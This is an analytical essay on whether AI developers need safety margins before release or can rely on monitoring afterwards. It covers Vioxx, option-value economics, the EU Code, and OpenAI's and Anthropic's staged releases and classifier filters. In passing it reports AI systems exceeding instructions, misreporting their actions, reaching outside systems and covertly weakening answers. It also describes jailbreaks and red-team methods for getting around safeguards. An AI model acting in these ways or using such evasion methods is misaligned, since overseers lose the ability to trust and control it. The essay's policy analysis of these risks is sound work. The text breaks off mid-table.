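David Graham, an official in the FDA's drug safety office, described the delay to the US Senate (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). He said that even before approval, a Merck study had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack at a low dose of Vioxx. In 2000 a second trial found five times the risk at a high dose, compared with another painkiller, naproxen. Merck said that Vioxx was safe and that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA changed the label about 18 months later, but Graham said this had no effect on how often doctors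 prescribed the high dose. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts that scientists urged the FDA to ask for more safety trials and that it did not.

Merck withdrew the drug after a placebo-controlled trial confirmed the danger. Graham's study estimated that there had been nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. He thought this was far too low, and used the risks seen in Merck's trials to estimate between 88,000 and 139,000 in the United States.

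Weak routine monitoring was part of the trouble. KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns* quotes an FDA director explaining that so many Americans have heart attacks anyway that the agency found it hard to blame the drug. Better methods would have helped. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British health records to compare patients' use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with their use in earlier months. This method detected the danger only after two years of sales, and comparing these patients with others who had taken the drug detected it after three.

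Graham put much of the blame on the FDA's structure. The group that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it, and it wanted 95% certainty of harm before acting. An AI developer that has released a model on a thin margin is in a similar position. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards and a board committee provides oversight, but the company's leaders can reject the recommendations. Ambiguous evidence will usually have a comforting explanation, as it did for Merck with naproxen. A field indicator with a limit set before release makes such explanations harder to accept, if someone has the power to enforce the limit.

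In other respects AI developers are better placed than the FDA was. A developer that hosts its model on servers it controls can inspect use as it happens and withdraw the model from everyone at once. 日本時事新聞 reports that when one of OpenAI's research agents reached an outside chatbot in September 2026, monitors noticed within 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the work.

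But people misusing a model may hide what they are doing and look for ways to make the model more dangerous, while patients do not hide their heart attacks from doctors or try to make a drug more dangerous. The harm from Vioxx also built up one patient at a time, so even a warning after two years would have spared many people. If a model helps someone release a biological weapon, most of the harm may come from the first case.

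## The view that the margin must be in place before release

### Harms that allow no second attempt

A developer that monitors a released model learns from what people have already done with it. Sometimes no one has been hurt, as when an outside researcher reports a surprisingly high score or a criminal tries an attack and fails. But the first sign that a model has become dangerous may be a successful attack. People who think the margin must be in place before release argue that a developer should not take this chance when a single failure could kill thousands of people, because nothing it learns afterwards would help the victims.

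In the earlier calculation, a response within six weeks cut the allowance from 16 points to 5.5 on the first view, while the second view requires the developer to have all 16 before release. The smaller allowance protects people only if monitoring works in time whenever it matters, and a single failure is enough to cause some harms. Someone can therefore hold the second view and still agree that monitoring usually works within six weeks.

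Repeated testing is an exception, because the developer can rerun its tests with newer methods without anyone coming to harm. But it could also do that before release. Release adds information from real use, and for the most serious kinds of misuse, that information comes from people trying to cause harm.

### The value of waiting

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, beginning with decisions about when to build on wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce a project's net benefit, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the project. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restated the argument as a choice over two periods. A government can build now, which it cannot undo, or wait until the second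 period, when it will know what the project is worth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dam would bring a gain of 1 in the first period. In the second period it will turn out to be worth either 10 more than the valley it floods or 8 less, with equal chances, which averages out at a gain of 1. Building now is therefore worth 2, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve the dam. But a government that waits can build only if the news is good. It gives up the first gain of 1 and gets a half chance of 10, which is worth 5. The value of being able to decide later, which economists call option value or quasi-option value, is

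*E*[max(*K*, *B*)] − max(*E*[*K*], *E*[*B*])

Here *K* and *B* are the second-period values of keeping the valley and of building the dam, and *E* is the average over possible outcomes. In the example this is 5 − 1 = 4. It is never negative, and it does not depend on the government disliking risk.

The argument fails if the government learns nothing by waiting. It would then have the same information in the second period, so waiting would be worth only 1 and the government should build now. Fisher stresses this condition, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also lists the chance to learn as a requirement, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. Likewise, the hypothetical developer's three extra months of testing were worthwhile only if they reduced its uncertainty.

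In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Delay can also cause permanent losses, such as the death of a patient because a useful medical model arrived a year late. The case for waiting therefore requires a harm that is permanent and much larger than the harm from delay.

### How fast to adopt a risky technology

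Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to AI. In their model, each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some of the industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. A more capable technology does more damage. An industry should adopt the new technology when

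*gain now* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *loss*

where *μ* is the current probability that the technology is harmful, *λ* is the rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is, *η* is the chance of being unable to switch back, and the loss includes all the later damage. As time passes without a disaster, *μ* falls and more industries should adopt.

The probability of a disaster, *μ*, falls only slowly. In their illustration, *μ* starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. A year without trouble lowers the probability only to about 19%, and 20 such years lower it to about 8%. The illustration also assumes that half of the industries that adopt the new technology could not switch back, and that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.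 If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Faster growth calls for more caution here because the possible damage grows with the technology, and because a short delay matters less when very large benefits can be expected later. If the damage in an industry is smaller than the benefits, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

These figures describe whole industries over decades, so a developer cannot use them to decide how many points of margin to leave. The rule also gives some support to monitoring, because a developer that can withdraw a model quickly has a lower *η*, which justifies earlier adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption can be best if regulation or something else prevents misuse.

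The economist Joshua Gans disputes how society learns about the harms. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a two-period model in which a harm comes to light only if people use the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, has a 30% chance of being harmful, and causes damage of 5 per period if it is. The first period then has an expected loss of 0.5. If society learns from using the technology whether it is harmful, and can drop it if so, the second period has a 70% chance of a benefit of 1, and adoption has an expected net gain of 0.2. If society cannot drop it, full adoption has an expected loss of 1 over the two periods.

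Gans compares four cases, where "optimistic" means that society expects the technology to do more good than harm:

| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Learning favours faster adoption | Slower if optimistic, possibly faster if pessimistic |
| In the laboratory | Learning makes no difference | Slower if optimistic, no difference if pessimistic |

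They disagree about whether learning depends on adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many industries use the technology. They chose this assumption for simplicity, but also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans replies that laboratory findings carry over only if the technology behaves the same way outside the laboratory. That is less likely when the outcome depends on how people react, as with AI in schools or a new social media algorithm.

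Each side is partly right about inability claims. Testers can measure in the lab how much a larger token budget adds to a score, but they cannot reproduce everything that millions of users will try. But Gans's reply is weakest for the harms that worry people who hold the second view. He is mainly thinking of job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he compares to the effects of earlier information technology. In his model, society still suffers the damage from the first period even if it can drop the technology later. With damage of 5 and no discounting of the future, learning raises the highest acceptable chance of harm from one in five to one in three. With damage of 1,000, the limit rises only from about one in 1,000 to one in 500.

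### When extra testing is worth its cost

An invented example shows when monitoring alone would be enough. A model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the irreversible harm it could do is valued at 1,000 units. Let *q* be the chance that, if the model is dangerous, the harm comes before an effective response. With monitoring alone, the expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 × *q*, or 50*q*. Extra testing before release costs 3 units and cuts the chance of releasing a dangerous model from 5% to 1%. With the same monitoring after release, the total expected loss is 3 + 10*q*. Monitoring alone therefore has the lower expected loss only if *q* is below 7.5%.

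| Chance that harm comes first (*q*) | Monitoring alone | Extra testing and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 3.2 |
| 7.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 15 | 6 |

Monitoring alone is cheaper than extra testing if *q* is below the break-even point of 7.5%. The example therefore doesn't support a rule that monitoring can never replace testing, but a developer that wants to rely on monitoring has to show that *q* is low. If it ran realistic drills, it would need about 40 successes in a row to be 95% confident that *q* was below 7.5%. If the harm cost 10,000, the break-even point would drop to 0.75%, and the developer would need about 400 successes in a row.

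A developer that cannot estimate *q* well should use its average value. If the developer thinks 2% and 30% are equally likely, the average is 16%, and the expected cost is 8 with monitoring alone and 4.6 with extra testing. But if the testing itself costs more than 40, monitoring alone is cheaper whatever *q* is.

The example also assumes that monitoring fails equally often for every kind of danger. If *q* were instead 5% for the dangers that extra tests would find and 30% for those they would miss, monitoring alone would cost 5, the same as if *q* were 10% throughout. Extra testing would cost 6 instead of 4, because the tests would mostly find problems that monitoring would have caught anyway. Developers therefore gain most from testing for the dangers that monitoring would catch too late.

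### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code comes close to the second view. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company divides each risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The company then judges whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for several kinds of error, including "under-elicitation of model evaluations".

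Under Measure 4.2, companies may proceed with release only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise they must take measures such as withholding or restricting the model, or adding safeguards, and then assess it again. They must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

Monitoring is an additional duty under Measure 3.5. Its main purpose is to gather information about "whether the systemic risk could be determined to not be acceptable", so it serves mainly to overturn a decision that the risk is acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires the company to report the details of its margin and the foreseeable conditions in which its case for release would no longer hold. These conditions could work like the limits on field indicators. If one of them occurs, Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its report. The Code separately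 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

None of the Measures expressly lets a company reduce its margin because it monitors the model, but a company could argue that the wording allows it. Measure 4.1 sets no size for the margin, so the company might argue that a smaller one is "appropriate" when it can respond quickly. It can also use what it learned from monitoring similar models. Measure 5.1 counts "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" as a safeguard, which could lower the risk the company has to accept. A company that argues this way is relying on safeguards as well as an inability claim, so its margin must allow for people getting around those safeguards.

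Measure 5.1 comes closest to letting monitoring make up for a thin margin when it suggests "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring". Under that approach, the company can admit more users if monitoring results are good, but the risk must still be acceptable, with a margin, at each stage.

### OpenAI's decisions to wait

OpenAI is known for learning from release, but in 2026 it repeatedly slowed or stopped work on models before releasing them. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. It had concluded this the night before, from several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing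 cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own framework required. OpenAI acted because it could no longer show that the model was below the threshold, so it put the burden of proof where the second view does.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models it intended to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company cited the evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face as its reasons. It also disclosed that its monitors had not covered every training run and internal use in which models could use tools. The new monitoring system is itself a substantial expense, adding about 20% to the computing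 needed for the work it covers.

OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in September with stronger controls. The pause had given OpenAI time to build safeguards for a model it knew to be capable. The episode is evidence that a developer can stop before release, but it does not show that OpenAI was keeping an elicitation margin.

On 28 September OpenAI held back its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). In tests, the model had proved able to go beyond a user's instructions and misreport what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised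 behaviour. This evidence is about what the model tends to do, so it has little bearing on a claim that a model is incapable, except that a more persistent model may also succeed at more tasks.

Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the halt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, argued that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions would not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

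Both also described limits to testing. Barez said tests cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation, so developers need to be able to detect problems and intervene. Baronchelli said tests of a single AI agent cannot always predict how a group of agents will behave. But as OpenAI found in July, use by a company's own staff can provide some of the learning Gans has in mind.

Keeping a model inside the company has its own risks. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released. Some wanted to reserve such models for internal use. But unreleased models had carried out the Hugging Face attack, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". To cover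 accidents of this kind, a developer needs its safety margin in place before it gives a model tools and network access, which may be long before release.

### Less careful rivals

Strict margins may also drive customers to less careful companies. If a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model, the public suffers the harm anyway. Suppose that, in the invented example, there is a 50% chance that a rival would cause the same harm regardless. Extra testing then prevents only half as much expected harm, and is worth doing only if *q* is above 15%. If the chance is 90%, *q* must be above 75%.

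One reply is that governments should impose the margin on every company. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a risky technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. If the developer in the example bore only a fifth of the harm, it would compare 10*q* with 3 + 2*q* and prefer monitoring alone until *q* reached 37.5%, five times the break-even point for society. Their remedies include a tax equal to the expected harm that a firm does not bear, and a temporary ban on the most dangerous uses. Both would also apply to the careful developer's competitors.

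OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including common testing requirements, because it thinks AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that governments should lead on regulation, and thought this mattered more than slowing development. Barez warned that companies might shape the rules for their own benefit.

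A national rule would not bind a developer abroad that does no business in the country, so the objection still has some force until other governments adopt similar rules. It is weaker the further ahead the careful developer is. Holding a model back may prevent little harm if a rival already offers a comparable one, but a developer whose model no rival can match for another six months can spend three of them on further tests and still keep its lead.

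## The view that monitoring counts only when release is limited

### Restricting first and widening later

The hypothetical developer has options between releasing its stronger model without restrictions and withholding it. It could give the version that scored 72 to a few hundred vetted people, or give it to everyone but block the requests most useful for an attack. It would then monitor how people use the model and loosen the restriction if the results are good. On this third view, the restriction provides the protection that a wider margin would have provided, and monitoring helps the developer decide when to relax it.

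A weakness of the first view is that monitoring does little about *D*, the gap that exists on the first day. A limited release addresses this by letting the developer measure *D* before attackers have access. Suppose the developer gives 200 vetted security professionals large token budgets and pays them to beat the score of 72. If they reach 84, the model is dangerous, but only people the developer trusts have it. If they have reached only 75 after three months, the developer has much better evidence than its own testers could provide.

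While release is restricted, the developer relies on its vetting or filters, not on a claim that the model lacks the capability. It can return to that claim once the evidence is good enough.

### From Project Glasswing to Fable 5

The best-documented staged release of 2026 involved a model that its developer already considered dangerous. That release is therefore evidence about safeguards, and it does not show that limiting a release can make up for a doubtful claim that a model lacks dangerous capabilities.

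Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the first stage, which began on 7 April. The company had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave the model to partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so they could fix their own systems. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, and planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. According to notes on the model's system card, also titled *Project Glasswing*, automated monitors watched for misuse but did not block the partners' requests, so the protection came from the choice of partners.

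Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Attackers cannot later use the flaws that defenders repair, so limited release makes the same model somewhat less dangerous, even without monitoring. But finding flaws had become easier than checking and repairing them, so this benefit lagged behind the number of flaws found.

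On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, provided each met its security requirements. It said at the time that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the release came less than three months after the company judged no existing safeguards sufficient.

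Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to the Glasswing partners on the day Fable 5 launched, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. In its launch announcement, Anthropic attributed the wider release to months of work on safeguards and did not cite anything its monitors had seen among the partners. Two months without misuse by partners such as Apple and Microsoft could hardly have shown that the model was safe for everyone else.

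Anthropic has widened access to the full abilities more slowly. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* set out a plan to loosen safeguards for vetted defenders on weaker models first and on Mythos-class models later. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes a further limit, under which users receive only certain outputs, such as a flaw or a patch, and the model refuses to carry out an attack. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest Mythos model was still available only to vetted organisations in November.

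### Fable 5's classifier margin

Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they detect, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported early on that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A teacher or an accountant, who would get nothing from a programme for vetted defenders, therefore gets almost the full benefit of the stronger model.

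Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk ones, such as developing exploits, even though security professionals also do the latter. The classifier margin consists mostly of low-risk requests, such as scanning public systems or looking for flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic blocks a large fraction of these, although it is not very worried about them. The margin also includes some plainly harmless work, such as debugging.

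Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. An attacker who slightly fools the classifier will usually reach only the margin, where the answers are of little use. Anthropic says this is what happened in June, when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. The report led to a temporary suspension of the model, and Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts routine coding more often.

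Stopping a few more harmful requests can mean refusing many more harmless ones. Suppose users make a million security-related requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A narrow filter misses 5% of the harmful requests and blocks 2% of the harmless ones. A wider filter misses 1% and blocks 10%, so it stops 40 more harmful requests but refuses about 80,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if one of the 40 could have shut down a hospital, particularly if the fallback model can handle most of the 80,000.

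### The narrower biology filters

At launch, Anthropic diverted most requests about biology and chemistry because it was worried about well-funded groups seeking help with dangerous research and about its models' growing practical skill. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

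Anthropic knew that the filter was too broad, but building a more precise one first would have delayed the model by weeks or months, so it released the model and refined the filter afterwards. Users soon complained, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers over the diverted questions. The filter also caught people asking about their symptoms or laboratory results.

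Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier blocks, describing harmless uses in detail and taking advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then retrained the classifier with new data produced from these rules and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. In tests before the August update, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. Fable 5 can now answer most everyday health questions and give doctors more help, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

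In this documented case, a developer used experience after release to shrink a precaution, but the case concerns safeguards, not an inability claim. Anthropic learned to recognise more of the harmless requests it was blocking, not that the model was less dangerous than it had thought. It reported how many fewer requests the new filter diverts but not how many harmful ones it misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced protection. A developer with a thin elicitation margin would need to know how much skilled users can get out of the model, which a count of wrongly blocked questions about blood tests doesn't measure.

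Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a further loosening in September. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect around 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Some of this reduction came from better filters. The rest came from a wider release, in which Anthropic let the public use the model to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them.

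The same announcement does contain an inability claim. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 knew more than Mythos 5 about chemical and biological weapons but fell short of the next risk tier in the company's policy. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of that finding, recommended independent checks. It also recommended giving the model more computing power in the tests, showing how its scores change with more, or justifying the amount used. Mythos 5.1 goes only to vetted users, which limits the damage if the claim is wrong. The life scientists among those users could also help test the claim, since they have the skill to notice if the model does something its testers thought it could not.

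### OpenAI's programme for defenders

OpenAI also limits its strongest hacking tools to people it has vetted. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company was putting less emphasis on restricting its models and more on verifying users. In May OpenAI gave defenders of critical infrastructure a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had trained mainly to refuse less. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says access should broaden as identity checks, monitoring and limits on approved use improve. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that by June security companies could build GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards into their own products.

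OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access in August. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work. OpenAI measured how often the models completed advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with them off, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Because removing the filters barely changed Sol's rate, nearly all of the restriction on these requests came from refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model.

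These figures measure willingness, so they cannot support a claim of inability. Sol did better than the specialised model in a test of turning a flaw in the Chrome browser into a full exploit, under the standard limit on the number of steps. OpenAI does make a claim about ability, which is that neither model reaches its "Critical" level for hacking. But it restricts access because of what the models can already do, and it did not say how far below Critical they are.

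### What a staged release needs

A staged release is more than a delay only if the developer commits itself to acting on what it learns. It has to decide beforehand which results would stop or reverse the release, what it would do then and who can order it. The fallback must also be working already, because building one during an emergency takes time. The hypothetical developer might write this plan for the version that scored 72:

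| Who has access | Condition for continuing | Response if the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| 200 vetted professionals, paid to raise the score | Best score no higher than 76 after three months | No wider release without added safeguards |
| 20,000 verified customers | Best score still no higher than 76 after three more months | Move customers to the version that scored 60 |
| Everyone | Repeated tests stay at 76 or below | Move everyone to the version that scored 60 |

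A limit of 76 leaves a margin of 4 points below the danger mark. With gains of 1 point a month and a response within six weeks, that margin covers 1.5 points of steady progress and a sudden jump of 2.5. If users can get 12 more points out of the model than the testers did, the release should stop at the first stage, provided the professionals find the same methods. The plan should also name a person who can stop the release and does not answer to the people selling the model.

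When Anthropic launched Fable 5, Opus 4.8 was already in service as a fallback, so the company could divert requests on one subject without withdrawing the whole model. Its limits were less complete, and it published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, only after the Amazon report. The score depends on how much ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Staff can raise the resulting level but cannot lower it. For the most severe class, Anthropic proposes to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

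If staff cannot lower a score, it is harder for them to explain away bad news the way Merck did with naproxen. The scale measures safeguard failures, but a developer could apply the same rule to an inability claim. If an outside researcher got a score of 78 from the hypothetical model, staff could argue that the true figure was higher but could not treat it as 74.

Anthropic enforces some of its later limits automatically. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, has three levels of access, and the two most permissive allow up to 75 and 25 users per organisation. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose this access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees violations. These rules restrict individual customers, but they do not give anyone outside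 Anthropic the authority to stop it from widening the programme.

### Unrepresentative users, commercial pressure and leaks

The first people given access may not be representative of later users. Glasswing partners wanted to repair their software and had little reason to hide their activity, so monitoring them reveals little about how criminals would use the model. A first group of 1,000 would also have only about a 1% chance of finding a method that one user in 100,000 discovers.

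Developers can partly answer this by paying people to act like attackers. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bounty programme in which more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The hypothetical developer would have to pay testers for raising the model's capability scores instead of for breaking its filters. Even then, its 200 professionals would not have a state's private collection of software flaws. The developer therefore has to keep some margin for what they cannot imitate, however well the first stage goes.

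Commercial pressure mostly favours widening release. Users notice when a filter refuses a harmless request, but nobody can point to the attacks it prevented. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. She also reported that the company changed one policy within a day. Fable 5 had been quietly giving weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI, and after protests Anthropic agreed to make these limits visible to users.

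Anthropic tightened its filters after the Amazon report, so pressure to loosen them does not always succeed, but in that case the US government was pushing for tighter ones. Customers also objected to the monitoring. At launch Anthropic required all customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. With Fable 5.1 it announced a system that stores the data on customers' own infrastructure, and it let eligible customers use the model with no data retention until that system was ready. The filters still checked their requests, but Anthropic had given up some of its ability to search past requests for patterns. On the third view, a developer that weakens its monitoring like this has less justification for widening access. Limits set in advance help only if they apply to the monitoring as well as the model.

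Unauthorized people can also gain access to a restricted model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few people in a private online forum had got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed where the model was from leaked information about the company's past practices. They had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks, but they still had access two weeks after getting in. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

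David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If each person has a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in, a group of 50 has about a 5% chance of a leak, and a group of 3,000 about 95%. A leak is less serious if the model is only possibly dangerous, like the hypothetical developer's, and the developer can still cut off access. Hardware security keys, which OpenAI has required for individual Daybreak accounts since September, reduce the risk from stolen passwords but not from an insider who shares his access. Keeping the group small reduces both risks, but in June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools to defend themselves.

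## Whether detection and response arrive before the harm

In the earlier calculation, the hypothetical developer noticed a gain within a month and restricted its model two weeks later. Most of the case for a smaller margin depends on this assumed six-week response. If the developer needs six months instead, its monitoring will mostly reveal harm that has already happened.

### The timing condition

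A safeguard can fail, for example when someone finds a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful requests. Or users can discover that a model does something its developer thought it couldn't do. Either way, some time usually passes before the risk becomes unacceptable, because attackers still have to plan, gather materials or break into a target. Monitoring works in time only if

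*W* > *L* + *V* + *M*

Here *W* is the window between the failure or discovery and the point where the risk becomes unacceptable. *L* is the detection lag, *V* is the time staff need to verify that an alarm is real, and *M* is the time they then need to put a measure in place. The earlier calculation combined *V* and *M* as response time, but they are worth separating because a company can often switch a model off faster than it can agree that it should.

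The chance that this inequality fails is *q*, which had to be below 7.5% in the earlier example for monitoring alone to cost less than extra testing. A developer therefore can't rely on its average delay. Suppose it deals with nine out of ten problems in 5 days and the tenth in 200 days. The average is 24.5 days, well within a 90-day window, but *q* is 10%, which is too high.

### A safety case with a one-month response

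*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through this condition for a hypothetical developer. The developer's AI assistant is capable enough to help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the developer can't claim that the assistant lacks this ability. Instead, the developer argues that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a set limit. The novice has little or no experience in the field, has less than $30,000, and needs more than two weeks for a serious attempt.

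The assistant refuses dangerous requests, and filters check the requests and the answers. The developer bans repeat offenders, and identity checks make it hard for them to open new accounts. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains its models every 24 hours to resist known ones.

The developer follows three policies:

1. Before release, it tests the model and its safeguards, and releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit.
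2. While the assistant is in use, it keeps testing the safeguards.
3. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, it corrects the problem within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

The tests rely on a red team, people the developer pays to attack its safeguards. Threat experts write a set of harmful requests, and each member of the team tries to get them answered. The team can spend months on this, search the internet for methods and buy jailbreaks on the dark web, as a real attacker might. The developer tells members when it would have banned them but lets them continue, and it counts the time they would have lost to the ban in their results. Each member's results form a curve relating hours of effort to the number of requests answered.

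The second policy makes this a safety case about monitoring. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises the work, describes the continued testing as a continuous signal of risk that lets a developer respond quickly as new ways around the safeguards appear. The testing is also more informative than a count of blocked requests, because the red team measures how much effort an attack would take.

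### The uplift model

Knowing that a jailbreak takes 50 hours doesn't tell a developer how many attacks it will prevent. Clymer and colleagues therefore convert effort into risk with what they call an uplift model. In slightly simplified notation, the expected harm per year is

risk = *n* × *h* × ∫ *p*(*s*) *f*(*s*) d*s*

Here *n* is the number of attempts a year, *h* is the average harm from a successful attempt, and *s* is the time a novice spends on an attempt. The distribution of *s* across novices is *f*(*s*), and *p*(*s*) is the chance that an attempt lasting *s* succeeds, so the integral is the average chance of success over all attempts.

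The developer calculates this risk with three success curves: *p*₀ for novices without the assistant, *p*₁ for novices with an unguarded version and *p*₂ for novices who have to get past the safeguards. The uplift is the risk with *p*₂ minus the risk with *p*₀. The paper's equation for the risk without the assistant contains *p*₁, apparently by mistake, since its definitions require *p*₀.

The red team's results supply the link between the guarded and unguarded curves:

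*p*₂(*k*/*v* + *J*(*k*)) = *p*₁(*k*/*v*)

A novice with the unguarded assistant makes *v* requests a day, so *k* requests take *k*/*v* days. *J*(*k*) is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. In the equation, a novice with the guarded assistant makes the same progress, but later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices make ten attempts a year. With the unguarded assistant, an attempt needs 300 requests at five a day, or 60 days, and then has a 10% chance of success. The safeguards add 90 days, which makes 150, and without any AI the same work takes 200 days. If 40% of novices would keep going for 60 days, 5% for 150 and 2% for 200, the expected results are:

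| What novices can use | Days needed | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 0.02 |
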